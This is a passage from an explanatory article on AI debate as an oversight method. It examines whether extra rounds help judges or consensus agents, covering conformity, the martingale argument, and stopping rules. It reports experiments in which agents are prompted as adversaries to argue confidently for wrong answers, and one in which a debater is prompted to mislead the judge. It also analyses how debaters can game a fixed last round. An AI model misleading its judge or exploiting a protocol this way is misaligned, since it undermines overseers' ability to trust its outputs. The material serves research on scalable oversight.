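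Suppose the judge votes eight times on each of two solutions to the same problem. After the critique, the correct one gets seven votes and the wrong one gets six. After the reply, the correct one still gets seven, but the wrong one gets five. The majority accepts both solutions each time, so the judge's accuracy doesn't change. But the difference in reward doubles from 0.125 to 0.25, which makes it easier for the model to learn which solution was better.

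Conversely, a judge can become too strict without spoiling the training. If a harsh critique lowers the correct solution from seven votes to three and the incorrect one from six to two, the judge wrongly rejects the correct solution, but the difference in reward stays the same. In one Google DeepMind run with the weakened judge, Bob was prompted to mislead the judge and made its verdicts worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as usual.

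This explains how extra rounds could help training without improving verdicts, and Elasky and colleagues say their results don't cover training. It is only a partial explanation, because Alice's reply also kept the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable.

### Judge strength and the starting point

Weaker judges have more wrong verdicts to correct, so the break-even condition is easier for them to meet. This fits the Google DeepMind results, where the reply helped only the weakened judge.

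A weak judge doesn't necessarily benefit from more rounds. The two smallest judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, gained nothing from the critic, with or without rebuttals. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B version reduced debate's advantage over consultancy from 14 points to about 3, because the stronger judge was better at judging the consultant's answers. Rebuttals helped the 35B judge no more than the 122B judge. In Arcadia Alignment's main tests, the judge had to answer with a single word. Letting it reason first on the programming problems barely changed the results with critiques and replies.

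The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues shows how much the starting point can matter. Its human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, but they started below chance, so random guessing would also have raised their accuracy, to 50%. Every debate had three rounds, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one round.

The human judges did better than that, but the margin is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. With so few people, the true accuracy after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. The consultancy group started near 50%, so it could not make the same easy gain. Pooling these judges with others who read a debate before discussing it in groups gives an accuracy of 61.3% after the debate, which is harder to attribute to guessing.

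AI judges without an assigned belief usually started much higher:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. If a judge starts at 85% accuracy, the share of its wrong verdicts that a debate corrects must be nearly six times the share of its right verdicts that the debate overturns, or accuracy falls. GPT-5.2 reached that ratio and Claude Sonnet 4 seemingly didn't, though they started with almost the same accuracy. Gemma's accuracy ended close to chance, so the debate turned at least a quarter of all its verdicts from right to wrong.

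Carro and colleagues also wrote a true or false belief about the general topic into AI judges' instructions. After the debate, accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% among GPT-5.2 judges with a false belief and rose among those with a true one. The debate seems to have given each group more reasons to believe what it already believed. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges were more open to correction, and the accuracy of those with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. More rounds probably wouldn't help a judge that reads every argument as support for its first opinion.

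### Does the judge check the arguments?

In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge also checked what the critic said. Where debate didn't help, the critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss-20B judge worked through the problem in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the proposal, but in 16% when it also saw the critic's opening. It then mostly summarised who had said what.

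Rebuttals partly reversed this. In the full debate, the same judge checked the problem in 31% of its correct verdicts, and for Qwen3-4B the figure rose from 25% to 53%. The samples are small and each figure has a margin of error of 10 to 13 points, so the increase for Qwen3-4B is the more convincing one. The transcripts from the Google DeepMind experiment suggest a similar effect, since the weakened judge looked more closely at the mathematics after Alice had replied. Judges may check more after a rebuttal because two conflicting accounts are harder to summarise than one.

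More checking didn't improve the verdicts of gpt-oss-20B or Qwen3-4B, though, probably because their critics provided no information they lacked. Five pairings are too few to show which of the two conditions matters more. The researchers also warn that the pairings differ in general ability and type of task.

A judge that doesn't check can still be right by luck. One of Arcadia Alignment's programming problems is to find the average number of steps a random walk on a star-shaped network takes to visit every point. A wrong program uses a formula that happens to fit the sample case. Two critiques test the formula on the smallest star with two arms, which is three points in a line, with the walk starting in the middle.

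The walk reaches one end in a single step and then needs four more steps on average to reach the other, so the right answer is 5. The formula gives 6, so this is a counterexample. The first critique incorrectly gives the right answer as 6 and concludes that the formula works here. The judge then gives the program a 59% chance of being correct. The second critique incorrectly gives the right answer as 4 and concludes that the formula is wrong, and the judge then gives the program no chance of being correct.

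Both calculations are wrong, and the second critique persuaded the judge only because its error supported the correct verdict. An error stated just as confidently could have led the judge to reject a correct program. In that case, a reply correcting the figure would help only if the judge could tell which calculation was right.

Even an informed critic can struggle to persuade the judge. In a separate test, Google DeepMind researchers trained Bob with the true answers while keeping Alice fixed, and Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. When they instead rewarded Bob for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, Bob improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict, which extra rounds can't do much about.

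### Hidden source material

The judges in the 2026 experiments see the same material as the debaters, so rebuttals can't reveal more of it. When the judge can't see the story being debated, each round can also add a new quotation or correct a misleading one, so extra rounds should help more.

Experiments in which the judge can't read the full story don't confirm that more rounds help, because they mostly compare something else. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trains debaters over several turns on stories that the judge sees only through quotations. It relates the judge's accuracy to how often each version of the debater beats the others, so it tests the effect of debater skill rather than debate length. The debates that Michael's team ran in 2023 varied in length, but the judges chose when to stop, so they don't isolate the effect of extra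 rounds.

The benefit of more rounds is also limited, because once the debaters have quoted the decisive passages, the judge can answer the question as well as if the whole text were visible. If both sides choose their best quotations first, as they have good reason to do when rounds are scarce, most of the benefit will come early. Testing this would require running debates of different lengths on the same questions, once with the story hidden and once with it visible.

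### Counting corrections and spoiled verdicts

A designer can test which of these explanations applies, using an AI judge and questions with known answers. A program can save a version of each transcript ending after each round, show each version to a fresh copy of the judge, and count how many wrong verdicts each round corrects and how many correct ones it reverses. Running the judge twice on the same version shows how many verdicts change even without another round.

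The test needs a lot of questions. If $c$ is the share corrected, $s$ the share spoiled and $n$ the number of questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c+s-(c-s)^2}{n}}$$

If a round changes 5% of the verdicts and raises accuracy by two percentage points, an experiment needs nearly 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. Elasky and colleagues' 976 programming problems are just about enough. Tests on their 120 logic puzzles or Arcadia Alignment's 28 questions would usually miss an effect of that size.

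Debaters who expect three rounds may save an argument for the last one, so cutting the third round from a transcript can make the first two look weaker than they would be in a two-round debate. To find out whether two rounds are enough, the designer also has to run some debates in which the debaters know from the start that they will get only two.

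## Do more rounds help agents who debate towards an agreed answer?

In a consensus debate, the agents who argue also decide. After answering independently, each agent reads the others' latest answers and may revise its own, until they all agree or reach the round limit. If they still disagree, the most common answer usually wins. With $N$ agents and a question $x$, agent $i$'s answer after revision $t$ is

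$$y_{i,t}=D(x;\ y_{1,t-1},\dots,y_{N,t-1})$$

where $D$ stands for one revision by the language model. In the usual design, according to Motger and colleagues, every agent sees everyone else's replies word for word and a vote settles the answer. They found that researchers had adopted this design by convention, without comparing it systematically with the alternatives.

### How a correct minority wins or loses

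In Du and colleagues' gem problem, a chest holds twice as many emeralds as rubies. If agent A gets the right total, 595, but agents B and C both double the diamonds instead of the rubies and get 665, a vote at this point would give the wrong answer.

If A takes the others' agreement as a sign that it has made a mistake, it switches to 665. All three then agree, and no agent argues for the right answer in later rounds. If B instead checks A's working against the question, it will notice that the emeralds depend on the rubies. If B then switches to 595 and A keeps its answer, 595 wins the vote. But the agents revise simultaneously, so A may switch to 665 in the same round, which leaves the vote at two to one for 665.

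When A gives in, the vote doesn't get worse, because it was already wrong. Debate makes the vote worse when two agents start with the right answer and one of them abandons it. The agents' average accuracy and the accuracy of their vote can therefore change by different amounts.

### Experiments with different numbers of rounds

In 2023, Du and colleagues found that adding rounds improved accuracy up to about four rounds, with little gain after that. Later experiments have mostly found that the gains stop sooner.

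Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, asked two small models, Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, whether people's behaviour in short stories was acceptable in a given country. The models answered, exchanged feedback and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model decided. Accuracy was highest after one exchange of feedback, at 79.7%, and stayed between 78.5% and 79.5% with two to five. Between one exchange and five, Gemma's own accuracy rose from 76.7% to 78.1%, while Llama's fell from 66.5% to 63.1%.

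These differences in final accuracy are small for a test of about 2,600 stories. The larger model also scored 79.2% on its own, so its decisions may have hidden some of the effect of extra rounds. Ki and colleagues varied the number of rounds for only this pair of models.

Wu, Li and Li (*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, 2025) used logic puzzles about knights (who tell the truth), knaves (who lie) and spies (who may do either). Three agents had to work out each character's role from what the characters said. They discussed one character at a time and could revise their answer after each discussion. Going through all the characters twice instead of once raised the share of correct roles by an estimated 1.9 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about one point to a gain of about five, so the increase is not statistically significant.

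Debating once did seem to help a lot, though. The group solved 17% of puzzles with four characters before the debate and 69% after it. With eight characters, it solved 3% before and 36% after. GPT-5 broke ties in the final vote, but this can't explain the whole improvement, because the individual agents' accuracy on the smaller puzzles also rose, from 35% to 77%. However, the agents also had many more chances to think about each puzzle. A fair test would compare the group with a single agent given the same number of steps and no discussion.

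### Adding a different model

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) followed groups of three agents through an initial answer and four revisions. Some groups contained three copies of one model. In others, a different model replaced one copy and either answered honestly or acted as an adversary. The adversary was given a plausible wrong answer and told to argue for it confidently without checking it.

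The table shows the accuracy of the original model's agents, excluding the replacement. The two larger models worked on hard mathematics problems, and Llama 1B worked on easier word problems.

| Agents measured | Third agent | First answer | 1 revision | 2 revisions | 3 revisions | 4 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Same model | 44.3% | 42.0% | 41.1% | 42.3% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Honest gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 69.8% | 71.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
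| Llama-3.1-70B | Adversarial gpt-oss-120b | 43.7% | 34.2% | 24.4% | 21.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Same model | 75.8% | 75.6% | 74.3% | 74.7% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Honest gpt-oss-120b | 75.9% | 80.4% | 80.9% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Adversarial gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 75.3% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B | Same model | 41.8% | 40.8% | 40.6% | 40.4% | 40.1% |
| Llama 1B | Honest Gemma 2B | 42.5% | 46.1% | 44.2% | 43.9% | 43.7% |
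| Llama 1B | Adversarial Gemma 2B | 42.2% | 36.2% | 32.7% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

Copies of the same model gained nothing from debating each other. With an honest partner, most of the improvement came at the first revision, and Llama 1B later lost two-thirds of its gain. The harm from an adversary built up more slowly. For Llama-3.1-70B, more than half of that harm came after the first revision, but hardly any of the benefit from an honest partner did.

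If the honest partner, gpt-oss-120b, was much better at these problems, the Llama agents could have made their large gain just by copying its answers rather than through discussion.

An honest outsider also helped when a group already contained an adversary. Nilayam and colleagues looked at problems that all the honest agents had solved at first. When two honest Llama-3.1-70B agents debated an adversarial copy, at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer on 30.8% of these problems. Replacing one honest Llama agent with an honest gpt-oss-120b reduced this to 6.1%. The second figure covers both gpt-oss-120b and the remaining Llama agent, so it doesn't show how much better protected the Llama agent was.

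### Conformity, repetition and drift

Conformity is probably the best-supported explanation for why extra rounds stop helping. Once most agents share a mistake, they usually keep it through another round. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, agents who started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents who started in a wrong majority corrected themselves far less often: 34.4% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5-mini, and only 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its groups.

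Other things being equal, final accuracy was higher on puzzles where the agents started without a clear majority. This fits the same explanation, since they had no majority to follow, although GPT-5's tie-breaking may have contributed.

Agents may also respond to disagreement without judging whether it is justified. In Nilayam and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-70B agents changed their answer at the first revision in 12% of cases when they debated copies of themselves. They changed it about as often with an honest outsider (42%) as with an adversarial one (44%). About 35% of the changes with the honest outsider ended in a wrong answer, compared with 90% with the adversary.

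In a further test, the adversary's responses ranged from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, and the quality of its argument made no consistent difference. But the test used three copies of GPT-4.1, one of them adversarial, and the adversary had hardly any effect in that setting to begin with. The result is therefore little evidence of how a more persuasive argument would affect agents who are easier to mislead.

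More rounds can also lead to repetition. Ki and colleagues attribute most of Llama's lower accuracy in longer debates to "dead loops", in which the discussion stopped making progress. Even without a loop, an agent who has explained its answer may have nothing to add and just rephrase the explanation.

Drift means that the agents gradually stop discussing the original question. They might start arguing about each other's wording, or about a side issue that doesn't affect the answer. Long transcripts could make this more likely. If three agents each write a 200-word answer and revise it four times at the same length, they produce 3,000 words, perhaps about a 30-word question. None of these experiments measured drift. If it were a major problem in the mathematics debates, accuracy should have kept falling, but it mostly levelled off. Drift may matter more on open-ended questions, where agents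 don't have to return to a definite numerical answer.

### Does voting explain the gains?

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that most of the improvement in consensus debates comes from having several agents, not from their discussion. They tested five copies of a model on questions from seven datasets and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two, three or five revisions.

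| Model | Single agent | Vote without debate | 2 revisions | 3 revisions | 5 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

A vote helps because independent agents make different mistakes. If five agents choose between two answers and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. But if they influence each other until they always agree, the vote is only as accurate as one agent. Debate can therefore make a vote less accurate even if the average agent gets no worse.

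Arithmetic accounts for much of the gap for Qwen. Its vote was right on 99% of the arithmetic problems before the debate and on 67% after five revisions. With arithmetic excluded, a debate with two revisions was about as accurate as the plain vote (73.4% and 73.2%), though five revisions still did worse, at 71.1%.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They model an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The weights are like coloured balls in an urn, with one colour per answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is the share of balls in that answer's colour. After each round, the agent adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it has read, including its own.

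Suppose three agents each start with ten balls, six of which are for the right answer. Each agent has a 60% chance of answering correctly, and everyone adds three balls after the first answers:

| Correct first answers | Probability | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13 = 69% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13 = 62% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13 = 54% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13 = 46% |

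On average, 1.8 of the three new balls are for the right answer, so the average new belief is

$$\frac{6+1.8}{10+3}=0.6$$

Some debates make the agents more accurate and others less, but their expected belief in the correct answer stays at 60% however many rounds they debate. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. In this example, a vote on the first answers would be right 64.8% of the time, and a vote after one revision 64.6%. The vote becomes slightly less accurate because the agents have all updated on the same three answers, which makes them more likely to be wrong together.

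### What the argument assumes

The theorem requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This condition holds when identical agents all read each other, but it can fail when they are arranged in a ring or a line and read only their neighbours.

When the agents differ, the group's average belief is still expected to stay the same, as long as everyone reads everyone else and has the same number of balls. Suppose one agent has nine balls out of ten for the right answer and the other two have three each. After one round, the strong agent's expected belief falls from 90% to 81% and each weak agent's rises from 30% to 35%, leaving the average at 50%.

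The more important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. In the gem problem, A's correct working would add one ball for 595, and B's and C's incorrect working would add two for 665. No agent would notice that B and C had misread the question. If agents can recognise a good argument even slightly better than they can answer the question alone, the theorem no longer applies.

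In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat across rounds, as the theorem predicts. But neutral mixing doesn't easily explain why Qwen's vote on arithmetic was less accurate than a single agent, which scored 81%, so the debate may have made the answers worse. Agents improved on Wu and colleagues' puzzles, which is also an exception unless the extra thinking time explains the improvement.

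Choi and colleagues tried to make revisions favour correct answers. When a program used the true answers to stop agents from abandoning a correct one, Qwen's accuracy after five revisions rose to 82.9%. This isn't possible in practice, and it preserves lucky guesses. Two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the true one. Letting agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority gave 75.2%, and making them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time gave 75.8%. Both beat ordinary debate but not the plain vote, which scored 76.9%.

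### Replies to the argument

Several replies keep the urn model but add something that favours the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be correct. It also recommends starting with more varied answers, which makes success more likely from the start but doesn't change how beliefs then develop. But in Wu and colleagues' experiment, showing agents each other's confidence had no significant effect on accuracy.

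*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique to the model, so an agent also updates on its own assessment of the arguments. If training makes these critiques favour the right answer, expected accuracy rises. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how agents learn from each other.

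*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much better agents need to be at judging arguments for checking to help. In the urn model, an agent who checks the arguments can add extra balls to the answers it finds convincing. This raises its belief in the right answer only if the right answer gets a larger share of the extra balls than of the balls from ordinary updating. If ordinary updating puts 60% of its balls on the right answer, a check that puts 55% of its extra balls there does harm.

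They also divide the gain over voting into three parts. Let $V$ be the share of questions that the first vote gets right, and $H$ the share where the vote is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer. Then

$$\text{gain}=H\,R+(1-V-H)\,I-V\,L$$

where $R$ is how often debate rescues an outvoted correct answer, $I$ is how often it produces a correct answer that nobody had at first, and $L$ is how often it spoils a correct vote. For example, suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions and someone has the right answer on another 15%. If $R$ is 40% and both $I$ and $L$ are 5%, debate gains about three percentage points. If $L$ is 10%, the gain disappears.

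Zhao and colleagues found no gain from debate with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting one with the newer Qwen3-4B. For a fair comparison, they gave the plain vote 20 independent answers, as many as four agents produce over five rounds. Across eight sets of questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% accuracy with ordinary debate and 71.6% with the vote. Most of this difference comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which accuracy was 50% with debate and 30% with the vote, a difference of 12 questions. The average gain on the other seven sets was 0.8 points.

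The martingale argument explains why discussion can fail to help, but it doesn't show that discussion must fail. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on small models from 2024, and stronger models may be better at recognising a correct argument made by a minority of agents.

### What carries over to judged debate

In a judged debate with assigned sides, the debaters can't talk each other out of an answer. If Alice has to defend the right answer, she will still be defending it in the last round, whatever Bob says. But the judge may still give in to a confident or repeated claim.

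The martingale theorem doesn't apply directly either, because debaters with assigned sides don't choose their answers according to what they believe. But the urn model shows what would happen to a judge who counted conclusions and ignored arguments. Suppose the judge starts with eight balls out of ten for the right answer. Each round adds one ball for each side, so the judge's confidence falls from 80% to 75% after one round and 69% after three. Extra rounds can help only if the judge evaluates what the debaters say. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate made the Gemma judge much less accurate. That judge may have had a similar problem, though the experiment doesn't show why its accuracy fell.

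Zhao and colleagues' formula carries over more easily. When one of the two debaters defends the right answer, nobody has to discover it during the debate, so only rescued and spoiled verdicts matter, as with any extra round before a judge.

The results for adversarial agents are harder to apply to judged debates. A debater assigned to the wrong answer resembles Nilayam and colleagues' adversary, but also faces an opponent whose job is to expose the mistake. Two honest Llama agents, both open to persuasion, may be easier to mislead than a judge who hears the opponent's determined reply.

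Researchers who study judged debate could also borrow the comparison with a plain vote. Instead of reading a three-round debate, an AI judge could use the same total compute to answer the question several times and take a majority vote. Arcadia Alignment found that averaging over many critiques had a large effect, which suggests that some of debate's apparent benefit might come from repeated judging.

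## When should a debate stop, and what should happen at the limit?

Most experiments fix the number of rounds before the debate starts. The designer then knows roughly what each debate will cost, and every judge reads about the same amount. A fixed limit also stops a losing debater from putting off the verdict forever.

The drawback is that the last argument goes unanswered, even if the other side has a good reply. A debater who knows which round is the last can exploit this. Suppose the debaters write simultaneously, and Alice has one strong argument. She has an 80% chance of winning if she uses it and Bob has no chance to reply, 50% if he does, and 40% if she never uses it. In a three-round debate, she should save it for round three.

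Now suppose the program ends the debate at random, with a one-in-three chance after each round. Alice does better to use the argument at once. She then wins 80% of the time if the debate ends after that round and 50% if it continues, or 60% on average. If she waits a round, she wins 40% of the time if the debate ends before she can use the argument and 60% if it continues, or 53% on average.

A random ending makes costs less predictable, though, and Bob may still get no chance to reply. The designer needs a cap on rounds, and debaters again have an incentive to wait just before it. With these odds, fewer than 3% of debates would reach a tenth round.

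A milder option is not to tell the debaters how many rounds remain. The debater prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) forbids a concluding paragraph because more rounds may follow. Hiding the number of rounds may be enough for a model that is only prompted to debate, but a model trained on thousands of three-round debates could learn when the last round comes.

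### Remedies for the unanswered last argument

| Remedy | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No new arguments at the end | In the last turn, debaters may only discuss arguments already made | A new claim can pass as a rebuttal |
| Closing reply | The side that didn't speak last gets one more short turn | Nobody can answer the closing reply |
| Simultaneous closings | Both sides write their last turn without seeing the other's | Both can add claims that nobody can challenge |
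| Marking | A program labels arguments that the other side had no chance to answer | The judge has to guess how good the missing reply would have been |

The ban on new arguments is hard to define, because a useful rebuttal usually contains something new. When Bob answers the passport objection by mentioning expedited service, he is replying to Alice, but she hasn't heard this claim before. Banning only new evidence also causes a problem, because a debater who spots a false quotation in the second-to-last turn may need a new quotation to expose it.

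A closing reply works best if it can address only the last argument and can't raise new ones. Otherwise, the other side is left with new arguments it can't answer. Simultaneous closings treat the sides equally but leave both sides' final arguments unanswered, rather than one side's.

Marking is easy if the debate has argument records, because a program can look up when each unanswered argument appeared and whether the other side had a turn afterwards. If the car conversation stops after Olga brings up the maximum speed, the computed status of Paul's claim is "out". The judge would see from the label that this status depends on an argument Paul never had a chance to answer.

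A designer could also combine marking with a closing reply. An AI judge would give one verdict on the full transcript and another on a copy without the last turn. If the verdicts match, the last argument probably didn't decide the debate. If they differ, the other side gets a closing reply. Some verdicts will differ by chance, but the only harm is an unnecessary turn. This suggestion would need testing.

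### Letting the judge end the debate

A designer can use adaptive stopping, which ends the debate when some condition is met rather than after a fixed number of rounds. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the debate ended when the judge decided they had heard enough. Each decision to continue lowered the judge's score by 0.05 points, on a scale where an answer of 50–50 without any debate scores −1.

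| Setting | Average rounds | Information gained per round | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 2.7 | 0.09 bits | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 4.0 | 0.01 bits | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 3.8 | 0.00 bits | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 4.2 | 0.01 bits | −1.16 |

The third column measures how much the judge's probability for the correct answer rose, on the same logarithmic scale as the score. Human debates were the only setting in which the average round's gain exceeded the points deducted for it. In the other three settings, judges would have scored better on average by answering 50–50 at the start. They still picked the right answer 74–80% of the time, but the logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A judge who puts 95% on the wrong answer loses more than four points.

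Judges of human debates also sometimes seem to have stopped too early. Of their wrong verdicts, 25% came after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Another 8% came immediately after the judge switched sides, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations.

That seems sensible, but these percentages amount to only about six and two debates. To tell whether stopping after one round made mistakes more likely, we would also need to know how many correct verdicts came that early.

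AI judges can have the opposite problem. The moderator in *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) is prompted to end the debate once one side is clearly better, but preferably after at least two exchanges. Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Meta-Moderator* that a moderator guided only by a prompt tended to use nearly all five available rounds, so they trained one.

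In one consensus debate design, a moderator reads the two debaters' current responses after each round, then either continues the debate or stops it and gives a final answer. Training rewarded the moderator for stopping when at least one debater had the right answer and for continuing when neither did. It received a further reward if its final answer was right.

With Llama 3.1 8B in every role, training the moderator raised average accuracy across five sets of questions from 52.7% to 57.3%. Accuracy was 51.9% when the trained moderator only picked the answer after three rounds, and 54.1% when it only decided when to stop and an ordinary AI judge picked the answer. Most of the gain therefore depended on the moderator doing both.

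The trained moderator stopped debates earlier, so it probably missed some right answers. Out of 500 general-knowledge questions, a debater had given the right answer before the stop on 351 with the trained moderator and 385 with the untrained one. But when a debater had given the right answer, the trained moderator chose a wrong one only 15 times, compared with 77 for the untrained moderator.

This reward wouldn't work in a judged debate with assigned sides, because one debater always has the right answer and the moderator would learn to stop after the opening statements. A designer could instead reward the judge for a correct verdict and subtract a penalty for each round, as Michael and colleagues did with human judges.

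### Stopping when the answers settle

In a consensus debate, the program can stop the debate when the agents agree. This saves money on easy questions, but it also ends it when all the agents have made the same mistake.

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tried to allow for this with a statistical test that researchers also use to decide when to end clinical trials. After each round, a judge model scores how closely the agents' positions match, from 0 to 1. The program compares how likely that score would be in a successful debate ($f_1$) and an unsuccessful one ($f_0$), and adds the result to a running total:

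$$\Lambda_R=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ln\frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}$$

Here $s_r$ is the score after round $r$. With a target error rate of 5%, the debate stops with a consensus if the total reaches 2.94, and without one if it falls to −2.94. In Morandi's worked example, a first score of 0.85 adds 4.71, which ends the debate at once. A score of 0.70 would add about 2.14, so the agents would need another round. If the total is still between the two limits after eight rounds, the program returns the best available answer and labels it as capped.

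Morandi tested this with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as debaters. The questions were arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

| Protocol | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K model calls | MMLU accuracy | MMLU model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on first answers | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
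| Statistical stopping | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32 |

On GSM8K, debates almost always stopped after one round. On MMLU, 99.5% ran to the eight-round cap because the judge's score didn't separate right from wrong answers. The average score was 0.95 when the agents converged on a wrong answer and 0.93 when they converged on a right one. None of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant, so a vote without debate was the best choice on both tests.

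The arithmetic result is also fragile. Morandi estimated $f_0$ and $f_1$ from 40 questions per test. If the agents get 99% of questions right, 40 questions average less than one wrong answer, so the estimate of $f_0$ must be based on very few debates. The recommended 50 to 100 debates wouldn't help much with agents this accurate.

Another approach is to stop when the answers no longer change. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, had eight copies of GPT-4o-mini debate for up to 14 rounds, counting the first answers as round 1. In each later round, every agent read the answers of two others chosen at random. One adaptive rule stopped the debate when the majority answer had stayed the same through two consecutive updates. A stricter version also required low uncertainty after each update, defined as

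$$U_t=\frac{H_t}{2\ln n}+\frac{c_t}{2n}$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $c_t$ is how many changed their answer. $H_t$ is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly the agents are split. The debate stopped only if $U_t$ was below one-third both times.

| Stopping rule | Average accuracy, five tests | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| After round 3 | 77.3% | 12,400 |
| Majority stable | 76.1% | 13,800 |
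| Majority stable and low uncertainty | 77.2% | 18,600 |
| After round 14 | 76.9% | 57,400 |

The fixed limit used the least compute partly by design, because both adaptive rules need two updates and so can't stop before round 3 either. In this comparison, waiting longer for the answers to settle brought no clear benefit.

The formula also allows a debate to stop while the agents are evenly split. If they are divided four to four and nobody changes sides, $U_t$ is only about 0.17, so the debate can stop as long as the program breaks the tie the same way each time. Stopping then saves tokens, but the tie-break makes the answer arbitrary.

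Agents can also keep changing their answers without making progress. If Alice and Bob persuade each other in the same round, they swap answers, and they may swap back in the next. If this continues, a rule that stops the debate only when answers are stable will never stop it. *HCP-MAD* (2026) checks for repeated swaps between two agents and, when it finds them, moves the question to a further stage with more agents.

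In a judged debate, the debaters usually can't change sides, so the program would have to watch for a stable verdict from the judge instead. A stable verdict can still be wrong, and it may only mean that the judge is no longer responding to new arguments.

### Stopping when no relevant reply remains

With argument records, the debate can also end when the side currently losing has no relevant reply left. In the formal argument game Prakken uses, a player wins when the other can't move. If all the arguments come from a fixed set of premises and rules, a program can check whether any legal reply exists.

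The program can't do this for arguments in ordinary prose. It would have to ask the losing debater for another reply and end the debate if the debater passes. A model trained to win has little reason to pass, because even a weak objection might work. If it does pass, it may have overlooked a good reply.

A second model could reject objections that repeat an earlier point or don't address the claim they dispute. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* instead prompts debaters to aim for new contributions and warns them that repetition carries a penalty. Neither method guarantees that the debate will end, so this kind of debate still needs a round limit.

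### Paying for disputes from the same budget

A cap on rounds doesn't limit a debate much if debaters can open side discussions that don't count towards it. *HEDGE* (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) describes a protocol that counts side discussions towards the cap. HEDGE is a shared memory that helps agents keep track of a long debate. The researchers trained it on simulated debates among three to six agents, with at most 15 rounds.

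When one agent refutes or strongly disagrees with another, the simulator pauses the main debate and opens a separate exchange about that point. The exchange continues until the agents resolve the dispute. A summary then goes into the shared memory, and the main debate resumes. Each exchange uses one of the 15 rounds, so four disputes leave at most 11 for everything else.

This works for agents who want to reach an answer together, but opposing debaters could abuse it. Each dispute counts as one round no matter how many messages it contains, so the round limit only partly limits the debate's length. One side could also use up the other's time by disputing trivial points. For a judged debate, it would be safer to count every turn and give each side its own allowance, like the two clocks in a chess game.

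In tests, HEDGE reduced the number of rounds. On ConflictQA, a set of questions with conflicting evidence, agents using HEDGE took 5.7 rounds on average and reached 57.8% accuracy, while agents using the strongest competing memory system took 9.2 rounds and reached 49.6%. When HEDGE stored every claim instead of selecting the useful ones, debates took 8.1 rounds and accuracy fell to 51.7%.

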